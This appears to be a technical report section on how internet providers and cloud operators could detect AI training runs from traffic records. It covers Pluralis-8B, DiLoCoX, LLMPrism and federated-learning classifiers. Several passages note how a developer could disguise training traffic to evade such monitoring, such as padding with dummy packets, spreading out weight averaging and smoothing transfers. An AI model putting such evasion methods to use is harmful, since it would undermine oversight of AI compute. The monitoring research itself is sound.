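### Pipelines without fixed neighbours

A fixed chain of machines works badly over the internet because the slowest machine holds up all the others, and training stops if one disconnects. SWARM, which Ryabinin and colleagues developed for cheap cloud machines that can become unavailable at any moment, assigns several machines to each stage and builds a temporary pipeline for every micro-batch. Programs called trainers, which hold no part of the model, choose the machines and send more work to those that respond quickly. If a machine fails, the trainer gives its micro-batch to another one in the same stage. Every five minutes, a machine may move from the least busy stage to the busiest, after downloading that stage's weights.

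A SWARM machine exchanges data with many others, in proportions that shift with their speed, so an observer would not see two steady neighbours. Some geographic pattern may remain, because trainers measure response times and so tend to favour nearby machines.

Ryabinin and colleagues also measured traffic in a load test on 400 cloud machines with T4 graphics cards. With activations compressed to 8 bits, machines in the middle stage uploaded an average of 318 megabits per second and downloaded 398. Machines with faster A100 cards needed 436 for uploads and 545 for downloads. In both cases, downloads exceeded uploads by a quarter. Averaging weight gradients within a stage, loading weights and other tasks added roughly another 100 megabits per second. These figures are averages over time, so they don't show how traffic rose and fell during the run.

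### A contributor's connection in Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B, which ran from 14 May to 23 June 2026, is the best-documented pipeline run over the public internet. Pluralis operated all the machines in the first and last of its seven stages and several in each of the middle five. Outside contributors supplied the rest. *Agora* is the company's own account of the run, and its measurements come from software on the training machines. Outside observers have rarely captured the traffic of such runs, so it has to be inferred from the design what a contributor's internet provider would have seen.

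In this run, trainers relayed activations between contributors' machines, which did not send them to one another directly. A trainer sent a sequence to a machine in the first stage, received the activations, forwarded them to a machine in the second stage, and so on. About 745 trainers were active at once, each processing one sequence at a time. A contributor's machine therefore exchanged data with hundreds of trainers, though perhaps with far fewer addresses if several trainers shared a server.

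Under this arrangement, a contributor's machine received more data than it sent. To save memory, it kept nothing after the forward pass. For the backward pass, the trainer therefore had to send the original input again with the gradient, and the machine repeated its forward computation. For each sequence, the machine received three payloads of 0.84 megabytes and sent two. Contributors processed roughly 80 sequences a minute, which works out to about 18 megabits per second up and 27 down, less than a tenth of what the SWARM machines used.

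The machines also sent traffic in periodic bursts. Machines in the same stage hold copies of the same layers, and these copies diverge as they train on different text. Every 20 steps, or roughly every 16 minutes at about 50 seconds per step, the machines averaged 5% of their weights. According to *Agora*, a contributor sent about 1,450 megabits (181 megabytes) each time to machines run by Pluralis and received the averaged weights back. Pluralis monitored one machine over 12 rounds of averaging, and its traffic spiked in every round while activations and gradients continued to flow.

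A new contributor's traffic was quite different at first. The machine downloaded a saved copy of its stage, then spent 400 steps, or about five and a half hours, taking part only in the averaging while its weights caught up. Its large transfers during this time would all have been bursts 16 minutes apart, much like those of a DiLoCo run. The steady exchange with trainers began after that.

Few contributors stayed long. The run recorded 669 joins, with about 61 contributors connected at a time, so the average stay was around three days, which is still long enough for more than 250 averaging rounds. Contributors often came back, so an observer might have to combine traffic from several visits by the same contributor.

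The run would have been much easier to watch from the trainers' side. At 170,000 tokens per second, it processed about 41 sequences a second, and every activation passed through a trainer. Together, the trainers would have sent about 5 gigabits per second and received more than 3. If they were all in one cloud region, the region's operator could have seen almost the whole run.

That opportunity may already be gone, because the company's next run, Pluralis-13B in September 2026, replaced the relay through trainers with direct routing between participants, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*. Contributors would then have sent activations directly to one another's addresses, as in SWARM, leaving no central point for an observer to watch.

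### Stages inside a site, rare exchanges between sites

A model can be split into pipeline stages without sending activations over the internet. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places a complete pipeline inside each cluster and synchronises the clusters only occasionally. In its example, each of two clusters has 16 workers, arranged as two copies of an eight-stage pipeline. At each synchronisation, a worker averages its stage's pseudo-gradient with those of the workers that hold the same stage elsewhere.

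When the pipeline stages sit within a cluster, the traffic visible from outside looks like that of a run that synchronises rarely, because the fast, regular exchange of activations stays on the cluster's internal network, where only the operator can see it. This design mainly solves a memory problem.

For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on three clusters, Qi and colleagues calculate that each exchange between clusters would transfer 533 gigabytes without compression. This would take 1.18 hours at 1 gigabit per second, while 500 training steps of one second each take only about eight minutes. They therefore compress the pseudo-gradients and run each exchange in the background during the next round of training. An observer would see long transfers that could fill much of the round, whereas the original DiLoCo produces short bursts separated by long silences.

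DiLoCoX also removes some of the regularity a detector might rely on. It adjusts the compression and the number of steps between exchanges as training progresses, so message size and period can both change during a run. A detector would then be less able to use constant message size to rule out incremental backups.

The largest test used a 107-billion-parameter model on 160 GPUs, with software limiting the links between replicas to 1 gigabit per second. It reached 3,728 tokens per second, compared with 10.4 for ordinary averaging at every step. This is good evidence that the method works over slow links, but the traffic never crossed the public internet, where other users' traffic and varying delays would have affected its timing.

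### Pipeline traffic and rare bulk exchange compared

The table compares a Covenant-72B participant with a middle machine in the worked example, which processes one sequence per second, and with an established Pluralis-8B contributor. The rates and ratios in the two pipeline columns are calculated from the message sizes above. The interval between bursts and the number of trainers come from Pluralis' records.

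| | Covenant-72B | Worked example | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | one burst every 21 minutes | about four messages a second | about five messages a second, plus a burst every 16 minutes |
| Average upload | 12 Mbit/s | 537 Mbit/s | 18 Mbit/s |
| Average download | just under 200 Mbit/s | 537 Mbit/s | 27 Mbit/s |
| Download per byte uploaded | about 16 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Partners | one storage service | two fixed neighbours | hundreds of trainers and a few averaging machines |
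| Tolerance for delay | minutes | fractions of a second | at most 80 ms to join |

Pipeline traffic is heavy unless it is strongly compressed. *DiLoCo* (2023) needed 500 times less communication than a comparable run that synchronised at every step, and compressing activations 100-fold brings pipeline traffic into a similar range. On average, a Pluralis-8B contributor uploaded only about 50% more than a Covenant-72B participant and downloaded far less. An observer could not reliably tell the two kinds of run apart by upload volume.

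Delay distinguishes the two kinds of run more clearly. An extra tenth of a second barely affects an exchange that takes 70 seconds every 21 minutes, but it slows every message in a pipeline. Ryabinin and colleagues measured the effect at 500 megabits per second. With layers as wide as GPT-3's, GPUs were busy 82% of the time without added delay and 60% with 100 milliseconds of delay, which is typical between continents. With the smallest model they tested, the share fell from 18% to under 3%.

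Pluralis admitted only contributors with a delay of 80 milliseconds or less. Those with the longest delays still processed about 40% fewer sequences than those with the shortest. Some of this gap was due to hardware, since distant contributors more often had consumer graphics cards. Bandwidth above the required 200 megabits per second made no difference.

Pipeline stages need quick replies from each other, which limits how a developer can disguise the traffic. In Streaming DiLoCo, a replica could slow its transfers to fill two minutes, but a pipeline stage that held back activations for that long would stop most of the work. Adding dummy data would be easier, because a contributor using 18 megabits per second on a connection of 200 or more has ample spare bandwidth to send meaningless packets between the real ones.

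The 16-minute burst would be even easier to remove. Averaging 0.25% of the weights at every step, instead of 5% every 20 steps, would move the same total in portions of about 9 megabytes, which would be hard to distinguish from the activations. The only obvious reason for Pluralis not to do this is the overhead of coordinating each round, and its own data suggest that more frequent averaging might even help training.

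### What minute-by-minute records would keep

In the worked example, an internet provider that records only the total bytes per minute between each pair of addresses would see two partners exchanging about 2 gigabytes with the customer in each direction, every minute, for as long as training lasts. Such steady, equal volumes are unusual and would be easy to find.

The records of a Pluralis-8B contributor would be less striking, with about 134 megabytes going out and 201 coming in per minute, spread over many partners. A busy file-sharing client or a small server could look similar, although its volumes would probably vary more with the time of day. The averaging bursts should still be visible every 16 minutes, with the same few machines at the other end. A burst that fell within a single minute would raise that minute's upload from 134 to about 315 megabytes. Slow contributors would produce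 a less distinct pattern, because their rounds took longer and sometimes failed.

Per-minute totals wouldn't show the constant message size, because each total combines an unknown number of messages. They also wouldn't show the order of messages, which may be the most distinctive feature of this traffic.

An observer who had the time and size of every packet could follow one trainer's exchange with a contributor. The contributor receives 0.84 megabytes, or roughly 575 full-sized packets, and sends the same amount back a fraction of a second later. Several seconds later, after the sequence has traveled through the later stages and back, the same trainer sends 1.68 megabytes and gets 0.84 back. The trainer returns to the same machine because the copies in a stage differ slightly between averaging rounds, so another machine would compute a slightly wrong gradient. A sequence took about 18 seconds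 on average to complete the whole trip, judging by the number of trainers and the speed of the run.

Few ordinary applications would repeat this pattern thousands of times a day with identical sizes. However, the pattern is predicted from the design, and real packets would be messier. Messages from different trainers can overlap, and a tunnel that combined all the connections would make them harder to separate. Overlap seems to have been limited, since machines in the middle stages processed an average of only 1.1 sequences at a time, even though their software merged sequences whenever several were waiting.

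In a pipeline with direct routing, an observer at two sites could also check whether a message that leaves one site arrives at the other, and whether the second site sends a message of the same size shortly afterwards. With fixed neighbours, this pattern would repeat for every micro-batch. In a SWARM-like system, each pair of machines would share only a small part of the work, so the observer would need to watch for longer or see more sites.

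### Counting tokens

Unlike the traffic of a DiLoCo run, pipeline traffic reveals how much text the model has processed. Every token has to cross every boundary between stages, so the volume grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Pluralis-8B sent 204 bytes per token in each direction across a single boundary, or about 102 terabytes each way over 500 billion tokens.

An observer has to know the data format to convert traffic volume into tokens. At 8,192 bytes per token, as in the uncompressed worked example, the same 102 terabytes would correspond to only 12 billion tokens. An observer with packet timing could count messages instead. If each message carries one sequence of a few thousand tokens, the estimate for the observed machine should be right to within a small factor, whatever the compression. To estimate the total for the run, the observer would also need to know how many machines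 share the stage.

Even with an exact token count, an observer still needs the number of parameters to estimate compute. Without compression, the observer can work out the model's width from the message size if they can guess the sequence length. Compression removes this clue. *Agora* describes tests that sent 40 numbers per token for a model with about 1 billion parameters and a width of 2,048. Ramasinghe and colleagues also sent 40 numbers per token, for a model with 2 billion parameters and twice the width. For the same text and number format, the two models' messages would be the same size.

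## How LLMPrism reads training jobs from flow records

The best evidence that flow records can reveal training comes from inside data centres. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, describes a system that reconstructs training jobs from the records of network switches, the devices that pass packets between servers. The system does this without access to the servers themselves.

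LLMPrism is a system for finding faults in training clusters. Cloud companies rent these clusters to customers who train their own models and don't disclose how. If one machine runs slowly, hundreds of others wait for it, and the company has to find it without looking into the customer's software. Much like any other network observer, the company has addresses, times and volumes but no content. It may even learn things that developers rarely publish. Avesani and colleagues note that technical reports on large models often omit how the developer split the work and where the machines were.

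### Grouping cards that exchange data

In such clusters, each GPU usually has its own network card, and a server typically holds eight of each. A flow record covers a transfer between two cards.

LLMPrism first groups the cards that exchange data. Each card starts in its own group, and for every flow record, the program merges the groups containing the two cards that exchanged data. It tracks the groups with a disjoint-set data structure. This method needs only one pass through the records and no examples to learn from. Different customers' cards don't need to exchange data, so separate jobs end up in separate groups.

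A single job can also end up in several groups, because some of its traffic never reaches a switch. Tensor parallelism produces the most traffic, but *MonkeyTree* (2026) notes that this traffic stays on fast links inside a server. The software also avoids sending data across the network between GPUs in different positions. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) explains that data going from GPU 1 in one server to GPU 2 in another first moves to GPU 2 inside the sending server, then crosses the network. GPU 1 therefore exchanges data across the network only with GPU 1 in other servers. LLMPrism reassembles the job by merging groups that share servers, which requires knowing which server each GPU is in.

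Suppose a job runs on six servers, A to F, each with two GPUs and two cards. The developer trains three replicas of a model, each split into two pipeline stages. A and B hold the first replica, C and D the second, and E and F the third. A, C and E hold the first stage of their replicas, and B, D and F hold the second. The two GPUs in each server share their stage's work through tensor parallelism.

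Nine pairs of first cards appear in the flow records. Pairs A–B, C–D and E–F exchange activations and their gradients. Pairs A–C, C–E and E–A average the weight gradients of the first stage, and pairs B–D, D–F and F–B average those of the second. The second cards form nine more pairs, for a total of 18 out of the 66 possible among 12 cards.

The first cards in the six servers start as six separate groups. Records for A–B, C–D and E–F merge these into three groups, A–C merges them into two, and C–E merges them into one. The other four pairs don't change the grouping. The second cards merge into another group in the same way. Because both groups occupy servers A to F, LLMPrism combines them into one job.

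Combining groups by server works well when each server belongs to one customer. On Alibaba's training platform, which Liu and colleagues describe, 83% of containers (isolated environments where customers run their software) use eight cards, normally a whole server. If two customers shared a server, the rule could combine their separate jobs into one.

### Finding the boundaries between steps

LLMPrism then divides each pair's flows into training steps. Flows between two cards follow one another closely within a step, with a longer gap between steps while the GPUs compute. The program looks for these gaps with Bayesian change-point detection, a general method for finding when a series of measurements starts to behave differently.

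For each new gap, the method compares two explanations. Either the gap belongs to the same pattern as the recent ones, or a new pattern has begun. The odds in favour of a change are

odds = h / (1 − h) × p(gap | new pattern) / p(gap | old pattern)

Here h is the probability of a change before looking at the gap, and the two p terms are the likelihoods of that gap under each explanation. The program estimates the old pattern from the gaps since the last change. For a new pattern, it assumes a wide range of possible gaps.

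Suppose recent gaps were all close to 20 milliseconds and h is 0.02. A gap of 23 milliseconds might have a likelihood of 0.1 under the old pattern and 0.001 under a new one. The odds of a change are then about 1 to 4,900. A gap of 2.4 seconds might have a likelihood of 10⁻⁹ under the old pattern and 10⁻⁴ under a new one, so the odds are about 2,000 to 1 in favour of a change. In practice, the time of the last change is also uncertain, so the usual form of the method keeps a probability for every possible time and updates them all with each gap.

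Change-point detection adjusts to the timing of each pair's traffic, which matters on a platform where hundreds of jobs run different models at different speeds. A fixed rule, such as "a new step begins after one second of silence", would be simpler, but it would fail for any job whose steps last less than a second or whose flows pause within a step.

### Telling pipeline pairs from data-parallel pairs

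LLMPrism then checks the flow sizes within each step. If they are uniform, it labels the pair "pipeline", because activations have the same size for every micro-batch. Otherwise it labels the pair "data-parallel". Training software typically sends weight gradients in several portions as it computes them, and these portions differ in size because the model's layers do.

Missing records can lead to a wrong label. In the example, suppose the records of one step for the first cards contain these flows:

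| Pair | Flow sizes | First label | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, C–D, E–F | all 34 MB | pipeline | pipeline |
| A–C, C–E | 210, 210, 150 and 60 MB | data-parallel | data-parallel |
| E–A | 210 and 210 MB, two flows missing | pipeline | data-parallel |
| B–D, D–F, F–B | 210, 210, 180 and 90 MB | data-parallel | data-parallel |

LLMPrism corrects the label for E–A by transitivity. If A and C hold the same part of the model, and so do C and E, then A and E must as well, so the pair must be data-parallel rather than neighbouring pipeline stages.

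Transitivity can also spread a mistake. If the program wrongly labelled A–B data-parallel, it would merge the first and second stages into one group and then relabel C–D and E–F as data-parallel too. The method therefore depends on the program rarely mistaking a pipeline pair for a data-parallel one. That seems reasonable to assume for ordinary language models, since missing records can't make a series of equal flows look unequal.

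After labelling the pairs, LLMPrism builds a timeline for each GPU. Replicas average their gradients at the end of a step, so the last data-parallel flow shows roughly when the step ended. Pipeline flows show when the GPU passed on its results earlier in the step. A step that suddenly takes longer, or a GPU that regularly finishes after its partners, points to a fault.

### How well it worked

Jiang and colleagues tested LLMPrism's job recognition on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs. They also tested whether it could identify how a developer had divided the work, using five jobs with known settings, each on 1,024 GPUs. One minute of flow records was enough for 100% accuracy. The reconstructed timelines were accurate to within 0.3%. That would be 90 milliseconds for a 30-second step, the typical length Liu and colleagues report for Alibaba's platform.

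Five jobs are a small sample, even though each contains thousands of pairs, because pairs in the same job share software and settings and so aren't independent tests. Five successes out of five are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% of jobs, at 95% confidence. The true failure rate is probably much lower, because the rules follow from how training works rather than from patterns learned from a few examples.

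Other researchers have found the same regularity. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) counts 65,870 occasions on which flows competed for the same links in a recording of an 18-billion-parameter model training on 256 GPUs. These involved only 1,488 combinations of flows and links, so each combination occurred about 44 times on average. *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* (2025) describes training traffic as unusually uniform for a data centre, because the machines in an exchange normally have equal amounts to send and start at about the same time.

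LLMPrism's two labels may not fit mixture-of-experts models, a popular kind in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks, or experts, which can sit on different GPUs. Liu and colleagues found that these models produce a different pattern of connections, though still a sparse one. In a thesis at Heidelberg University, Borzyk found that theoretical formulas predicted measured traffic very accurately for data parallelism but underestimated traffic between experts, partly because of routing overhead. The amount of data sent to an expert can vary with the text. When it does, LLMPrism's size rule would label the pair of GPUs data-parallel, even though they hold different parts of the model.

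A more serious limitation for detection is that LLMPrism was tested on a training platform, where nearly every large group of cards is training a model. A program that called every group a training job would recognise training about as well as LLMPrism. The tests measure how well LLMPrism separates jobs and reads their structure, but they provide almost no information about its false-positive rate on other traffic.

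LLMPrism could mistake a weather simulation for a training job. In the simulation, each machine models one region and exchanges data about its borders with neighbouring machines after every time step. LLMPrism's grouping would put the machines into one job, and its change-point detection would find regular steps. Each pair of machines would probably exchange messages of constant size, so the size rule would label each pair "pipeline". The result would look like a model split across many stages.

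### Related systems start with more information

SkeletonHunter, which Liu and colleagues built at Alibaba Cloud, is the system most similar to LLMPrism. It monitors a platform with more than 40,000 GPUs and about 2,000 training tasks at a time. Like Huawei, Alibaba can't see how its customers divide their models. SkeletonHunter analyzes each card's throughput, measured once a second, rather than which endpoints exchange data with each other, as LLMPrism does.

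Throughput rises and falls with the training steps. SkeletonHunter uses a short-time Fourier transform to convert each card's throughput curve into a spectrum that shows which frequencies are strongest at which times. It then groups cards with similar spectra. The groups should be as equal in size as possible, the typical group size must divide the total number of cards evenly, and no group may contain two cards from the same server.

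One of the paper's examples has 512 GPUs, with eight replicas of eight pipeline stages and each stage split across eight GPUs. The correct result is 64 groups of eight, each containing the GPUs in the same position in all eight replicas. SkeletonHunter then orders the stages by their delays, since a burst reaches the first stage before the second. Once it knows the structure, it has to test only nine connections per GPU instead of 64.

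SkeletonHunter detected 99.3% of network failures with 98.2% precision, but Liu and colleagues give no comparable figure for how often it groups the cards correctly. It also has an easier problem than LLMPrism, because the platform already provides a list of every task and its cards. Even so, Liu and colleagues warn that it can misread tasks that use new kinds of parallelism or in which customers are only debugging their software.

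The method is still interesting for an outside observer because it doesn't require knowing which machines communicate with each other. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged files only through Cloudflare, but their throughput curves should have risen together every 21 minutes. A shared rhythm is weaker evidence when the observer has no list of participants, because thousands of unrelated companies may run hourly backups and would have similar spectra.

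Other operators combine network records with information from the machines. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) matches traffic to individual jobs by adding custom logging to NCCL, the NVIDIA library that GPUs use to exchange data. This suits a data-centre operator but isn't available to someone who sees only the traffic.

Less detailed network records may not be enough, even inside a data centre. *SAKURAONE* (2026) examined jobs on a cluster used by a single organisation, but it had only the total bytes passing through the switches and could not assign this traffic to individual jobs. During one job's peak, another job on six machines in the same part of the network inflated the totals. Measuring every 60 seconds also smoothed out bursts shorter than a second. LLMPrism can assign traffic to individual jobs because its records identify both ends of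 every flow.

### Applying the method to machines on the internet

LLMPrism's grouping by contact would be one of the first steps to fail on an ordinary network. It works on a training platform because cards there exchange data only with others in the same job, whereas internet users all contact the same search engines, video services and cloud companies. If a provider grouped its customers this way, almost all of them would end up in one group within minutes.

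The provider could ignore popular destinations, but this would also remove the only connection between Covenant-72B's participants, which is their shared storage at Cloudflare. Counting only large, repeated transfers would only partly solve the problem, because many companies send their backups to the same few storage services.

Grouping would work better for runs whose machines connect directly, and it might work even with an incomplete view of the traffic. Suppose the six servers in the example were at six separate sites, and a provider served only A and D. A exchanges data with B, C and E, while D exchanges data with B, C and F. The two sets of partners overlap, so the provider could find all six participants from two customers. But in a ring of 20 replicas, each customer has only two neighbours, so two customers would expose at most six of the 20 participants.

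The operator of a training platform can easily tell how many GPUs a job uses, because a job with 1,024 network cards normally has 1,024 GPUs. If each GPU performs at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, that job needs at least 113 days to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The operator could therefore rule out many jobs using flow records and a list of its own hardware. An internet provider can't, because a site may appear as a single address however many machines it contains, and synchronisation traffic doesn't reveal how many GPUs the site has.

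The size rule would perform worst, because it would mislabel both of the best-documented kinds of internet training run. Covenant-72B's participants each held a full copy of the model, but they uploaded files of nearly constant size, so LLMPrism would label their traffic pipeline-parallel. In Pluralis-8B, a trainer sent a contributor 0.84 megabytes in the forward pass and 1.68 in the backward pass. LLMPrism would label that connection data-parallel because the sizes differ, although it carried activations between pipeline stages.

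The balance between data-parallel and pipeline traffic is also different in decentralized training than in a data centre. For data centres, *MonkeyTree* puts data-parallel traffic at 7.5 times the volume of pipeline traffic for a Llama model and 29.4 times for a GPT model. A Pluralis-8B contributor instead uploaded about 12 times as much data for activations and gradients (pipeline traffic) as for averaging weights (data-parallel traffic). A detector would need new rules for training over the internet, and probably different ones for each design.

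Flow records also contain less information on the internet. Programs often send many messages over one long connection, which a router may summarise in a single record or split into several at fixed intervals. The size of a record then depends on the router's settings as much as on the size of a message. Change-point detection may also miss a gap within a long connection, because the gap may not appear in the records. The method would fail completely if a developer slowed the transfers until they merged into a steady stream.

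Repetition should carry over much better, although it takes longer to observe. At 30 seconds per step, one minute of records would contain two steps, while two rounds of Covenant-72B lasted 42 minutes. A day of records would contain almost 70 rounds. Precise timing should still be feasible, since an error of 0.3% in a 21-minute round is nearly four seconds, far more than the usual variation in internet delays.

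Machines in a decentralized run may also keep the same partners long enough for an observer to detect the pattern. More than half of the containers on Alibaba's platform run for less than an hour, whereas contributors to Pluralis-8B stayed for about three days on average and kept averaging weights with the same few machines. An observer could look for machines that exchange data with the same partners at a fixed interval, without knowing anything about the model.

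A version of LLMPrism for the internet might therefore keep the search for repeated exchanges, restrict the grouping to direct connections and drop the size rule. Its success would depend on how often backups, file sharing and scientific computing produce the same pattern. A national network carries so many connections that even rare coincidences would produce many false matches. Measuring how often they occur requires a test with plenty of ordinary traffic. LLMPrism and SkeletonHunter were tested on platforms built for training, so neither test included much of it.

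## Classifiers trained on federated-learning traffic

Federated learning is the closest relative of decentralized training for which researchers have built traffic classifiers, and some tests of these classifiers include ordinary traffic, such as web browsing and video calls. Some of the scores look excellent, but it isn't clear whether the classifiers recognise training or something else about the recordings.

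### The same loop at a smaller scale

In federated learning, devices train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to the participating devices, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data, such as a hospital's patient records, and returns an update. The server averages the updates and starts the next round. DiLoCo follows the same loop, and its developers describe it as a variant of federated averaging, the standard federated-learning method. Federated learning and DiLoCo must also both handle unequal machines that join and leave during training, which Epoch AI lists among the main difficulties of decentralized training.

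*FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) describes a federated round as a burst of downloads when the new model arrives, near-silence while the client trains, and a burst of uploads when it returns its update. DiLoCo traffic has the same basic pattern. In both, the size of the bursts depends on the number of parameters, and the length of the silence depends on the local training.

People use federated learning mainly to keep data private, often on phones and small computers, so the models tend to be much smaller than Covenant-72B. The largest model in the best-known detection study took up 13 megabytes. A single upload in Covenant-72B was about 150 times as large, even after compression. Federated-learning rounds are also shorter. Undisturbed rounds in the *FLINT* experiments took an average of 26 or 44 seconds, depending on the model, while those in Covenant-72B took 21 minutes.

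The ratio of downloads to uploads can also differ. A federated client normally downloads one model and uploads one update of similar size, whereas a Covenant-72B participant downloaded about 16 files for each one it uploaded. A classifier that relies on upload and download volumes being similar could therefore miss such a participant.

### Recognising federated learning from 20 packets

In 2024, Boiano, Detomas and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano tested whether a network operator could recognise federated-learning traffic almost immediately (*First Steps Towards Federated Learning Network Traffic Detection*). They were working on a project in which hospitals jointly train models for stroke care, and they wanted operators to be able to prioritise this traffic and hospital firewalls to apply special rules to it.

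The federated traffic came from Flower, a popular open-source framework. The server ran in Google's or Amazon's cloud in central Europe, and between five and 11 clients ran as containers on a single workstation in Milan. The researchers varied the number of clients, the number of rounds, the size of the model and the protocol Flower used to send it. They captured more than 16,000 connections, or flows.

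The comparison traffic came from five laptops that researchers used for ordinary work over three days. The laptops connected through a Wi-Fi access point configured as similarly as possible to the federated clients. The recording contained about 100,000 flows of web browsing, email, calls, video streaming and large downloads.

The researchers removed acknowledgement packets that carried no data and divided each flow into windows of 20 packets. For each window, they calculated the minimum, maximum, average, standard deviation and kurtosis (a measure of how extreme the outliers are) of the packet sizes, and the same five figures for the gaps between packets. They calculated these ten figures and the packet count for uploads, downloads and both together, which made 33 features, none of them addresses or ports.

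They then trained two classifiers, a random forest and a neural network that processed the packets in order. The random forest combined the votes of 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. They trained the classifiers on windows from models of 55 and 733 kilobytes with the server at Google, and tested them with 13-megabyte models and the server at either Google or Amazon.

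| Classifier | Server in the test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Google | 97.7% | 0.11% | 98.8% |
| Random forest | Amazon | 91.0% | 0.11% | 95.5% |
| Neural network | Google | 88.0% | 4.7% | 91.6% |
| Neural network | Amazon | 81.4% | 4.8% | 88.3% |

The random forest generalised well to a model almost 18 times larger than any in its training data. This is partly to be expected, because a 20-packet window contains very little information about the size of the whole transfer. A 13-megabyte model fills about 9,000 full-sized packets.

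After the server was moved to Amazon, the random forest missed 9.0% of the windows of federated-learning traffic, up from 2.3%. The Amazon server had a different processor and less memory, but it was in the same part of Europe and ran the same software. The training had not changed, so the classifier must have learned something about the server or the route to it.

The false-positive rate is harder to trust than the detection rate. Boiano and colleagues kept each federated experiment entirely in either the training or the test data, but they assigned windows of everyday traffic at random, so two windows from the same video call could be split between the two sets. The 0.11% is how often the classifier wrongly flagged traffic from laptops that were also in the training data, and it amounts to a few dozen windows at most.

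The false-alarm rate is also per window. A 2-gigabyte backup would fill about 67,000 windows, and if the rate held for backups, about 74 would trigger false alarms. Even without monitoring a whole country, an operator would need a rule for combining results from multiple windows before investigating anyone.

Boiano and colleagues plot a client's traffic over eight rounds, and the plot clearly shows regular bursts. They chose to leave this rhythm out of the classifier because waiting for it would delay detection. For a search lasting weeks, this is the study's most important limitation. An investigator looking for an 80-day run has time to wait, and the study provides little information about the kind of evidence that would help most. The researchers also deferred work on traffic encrypted with TLS (the standard encryption for web traffic) or sent through SSH tunnels.

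Later work at the same university raised accuracy to 99%, again with 20-packet windows and labelled examples of both kinds of traffic. Two methods that don't need such labels were less accurate. An isolation forest, which looks for data points that are easy to separate from the rest, reached 80%. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct familiar traffic and reconstructs unfamiliar traffic poorly, reached 89%.

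Methods of this kind are attractive because nobody can collect labelled examples of everything people do on the internet. But one error in every five or ten decisions is far too many for searching ordinary traffic, unless combining the decisions from many windows removes most of the errors. Combining them won't do that if the errors are systematic, for example if the method flags every window of a certain kind of backup.

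### Inferring the kind of model over Wi-Fi

A group led from George Mason University has instead studied classifiers meant to infer what kind of neural network a client is training. An attacker could use that information to choose a suitable attack.

*Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) describes an early experiment in which the server and all the clients ran on one computer. The best classifier correctly identified whether each of the 23 test recordings came from a convolutional network (CNN), used mainly for images, or a recurrent network (RNN), used for sequences such as sensor readings. With only 23 recordings, the true error rate could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. Shuvo and Hossain say the classifier probably adapted too closely to their small dataset.

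Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, repeated the experiment over encrypted Wi-Fi with three different clients: a small NVIDIA computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook. The observer recorded packets at the access point but could not read them, and divided the recordings into windows of 250 to 300 seconds.

FLARE uses two sets of features for each window. The flow-level features summarise the traffic as a whole, including packets per second and the spread of packet sizes in each direction. The packet-level features count the packets of each size and describe the first and last packets in the window. A random forest makes a prediction from each set, and a final classifier combines the two predictions.

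The researchers report F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

A score of 1 means no errors of either kind. In the closed-world test, the classifier met only the kinds of model it had been trained on. The open-world test added unfamiliar ones. These are the scores with boosted decision trees as the final classifier:

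| Features | CNN, closed | CNN, open | RNN, closed | RNN, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-level | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Packet-level | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Packet details helped when all the models were familiar, but they were almost useless for CNNs in the open-world test, which included unfamiliar models. In that test, flow-level features did slightly better alone than combined with packet details. This might be good news for an observer with only flow records, because coarse patterns seem to carry over better than exact packet sizes. But the scores varied a lot between test runs. For example, with a simpler final classifier, the flow-level score for CNNs in the open-world test was 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

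FLARE's open-world test added other kinds of neural network, and some of the classifier's mistakes came from unfamiliar models whose traffic resembled that of a CNN. FLARE was never tested on whether any training is taking place, so a high score in this test doesn't show that it can distinguish training from a backup.

Even when FLARE distinguishes RNNs from CNNs, it may be detecting model size or round length rather than architecture. The RNNs all trained on sequence data, while the CNNs trained mostly on images, and the two groups sent updates of different sizes at different intervals. The method would still work for an attacker if the same association holds elsewhere, but it would be of little use for finding large language models, which nearly all belong to a third family, the transformers.

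The window length would also have to change. FLARE's scores improved as windows grew from one minute to four, stayed stable until about seven minutes, and then fell because longer windows averaged several rounds and idle periods together. A five-minute window placed at random in the Covenant-72B run would miss the exchange completely about 70% of the time.

### Inferring the kind of model over 5G

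An outsider can't record individual packets on a 5G network, because encryption hides where each one begins and ends. But the base station broadcasts unencrypted instructions for when each device should send or receive data, and how much. FLINT, the group's third system, uses these instructions to classify models.

A radio receiver near the base station records the time, direction and size of each scheduled transfer. Devices change their temporary identifiers whenever they reconnect, so a program must first group the identifiers by device. Two identifiers that are active at the same time must belong to different devices, but if one disappears just before another appears, they may belong to the same device. In a ten-minute test with three devices and eight identifiers, the program grouped them all correctly.

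Shuvo and colleagues then divided the recordings into five-minute windows and built three classifiers. One measures how activity is distributed over short and long timescales, one measures the length and regularity of the rounds, and one follows how the traffic changes from round to round. A final classifier combines their predictions.

FLINT distinguished CNNs, RNNs and transformers with an average F1 score of 0.930. The classifier based on the timing of the training rounds scored 0.909 on its own. RNNs were the easiest to recognise, at 0.978, and most errors were between CNNs and transformers.

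For comparison, the researchers adapted FLARE's simpler statistics to the same data and reached only 0.834. They conclude that coarse statistics are not enough to separate modern model families, because different families can transfer similar amounts of data, so an observer has to look at how the traffic changes over time.

Much of FLINT's advantage in these scores came from reconstructing missing data. The receiver misses some instructions, and FLINT fills the gaps with simulated transfers based on the rest of the recording. With the gaps filled the same way, the simpler statistics reached 0.877. This reconstruction would matter less to an internet provider with complete records.

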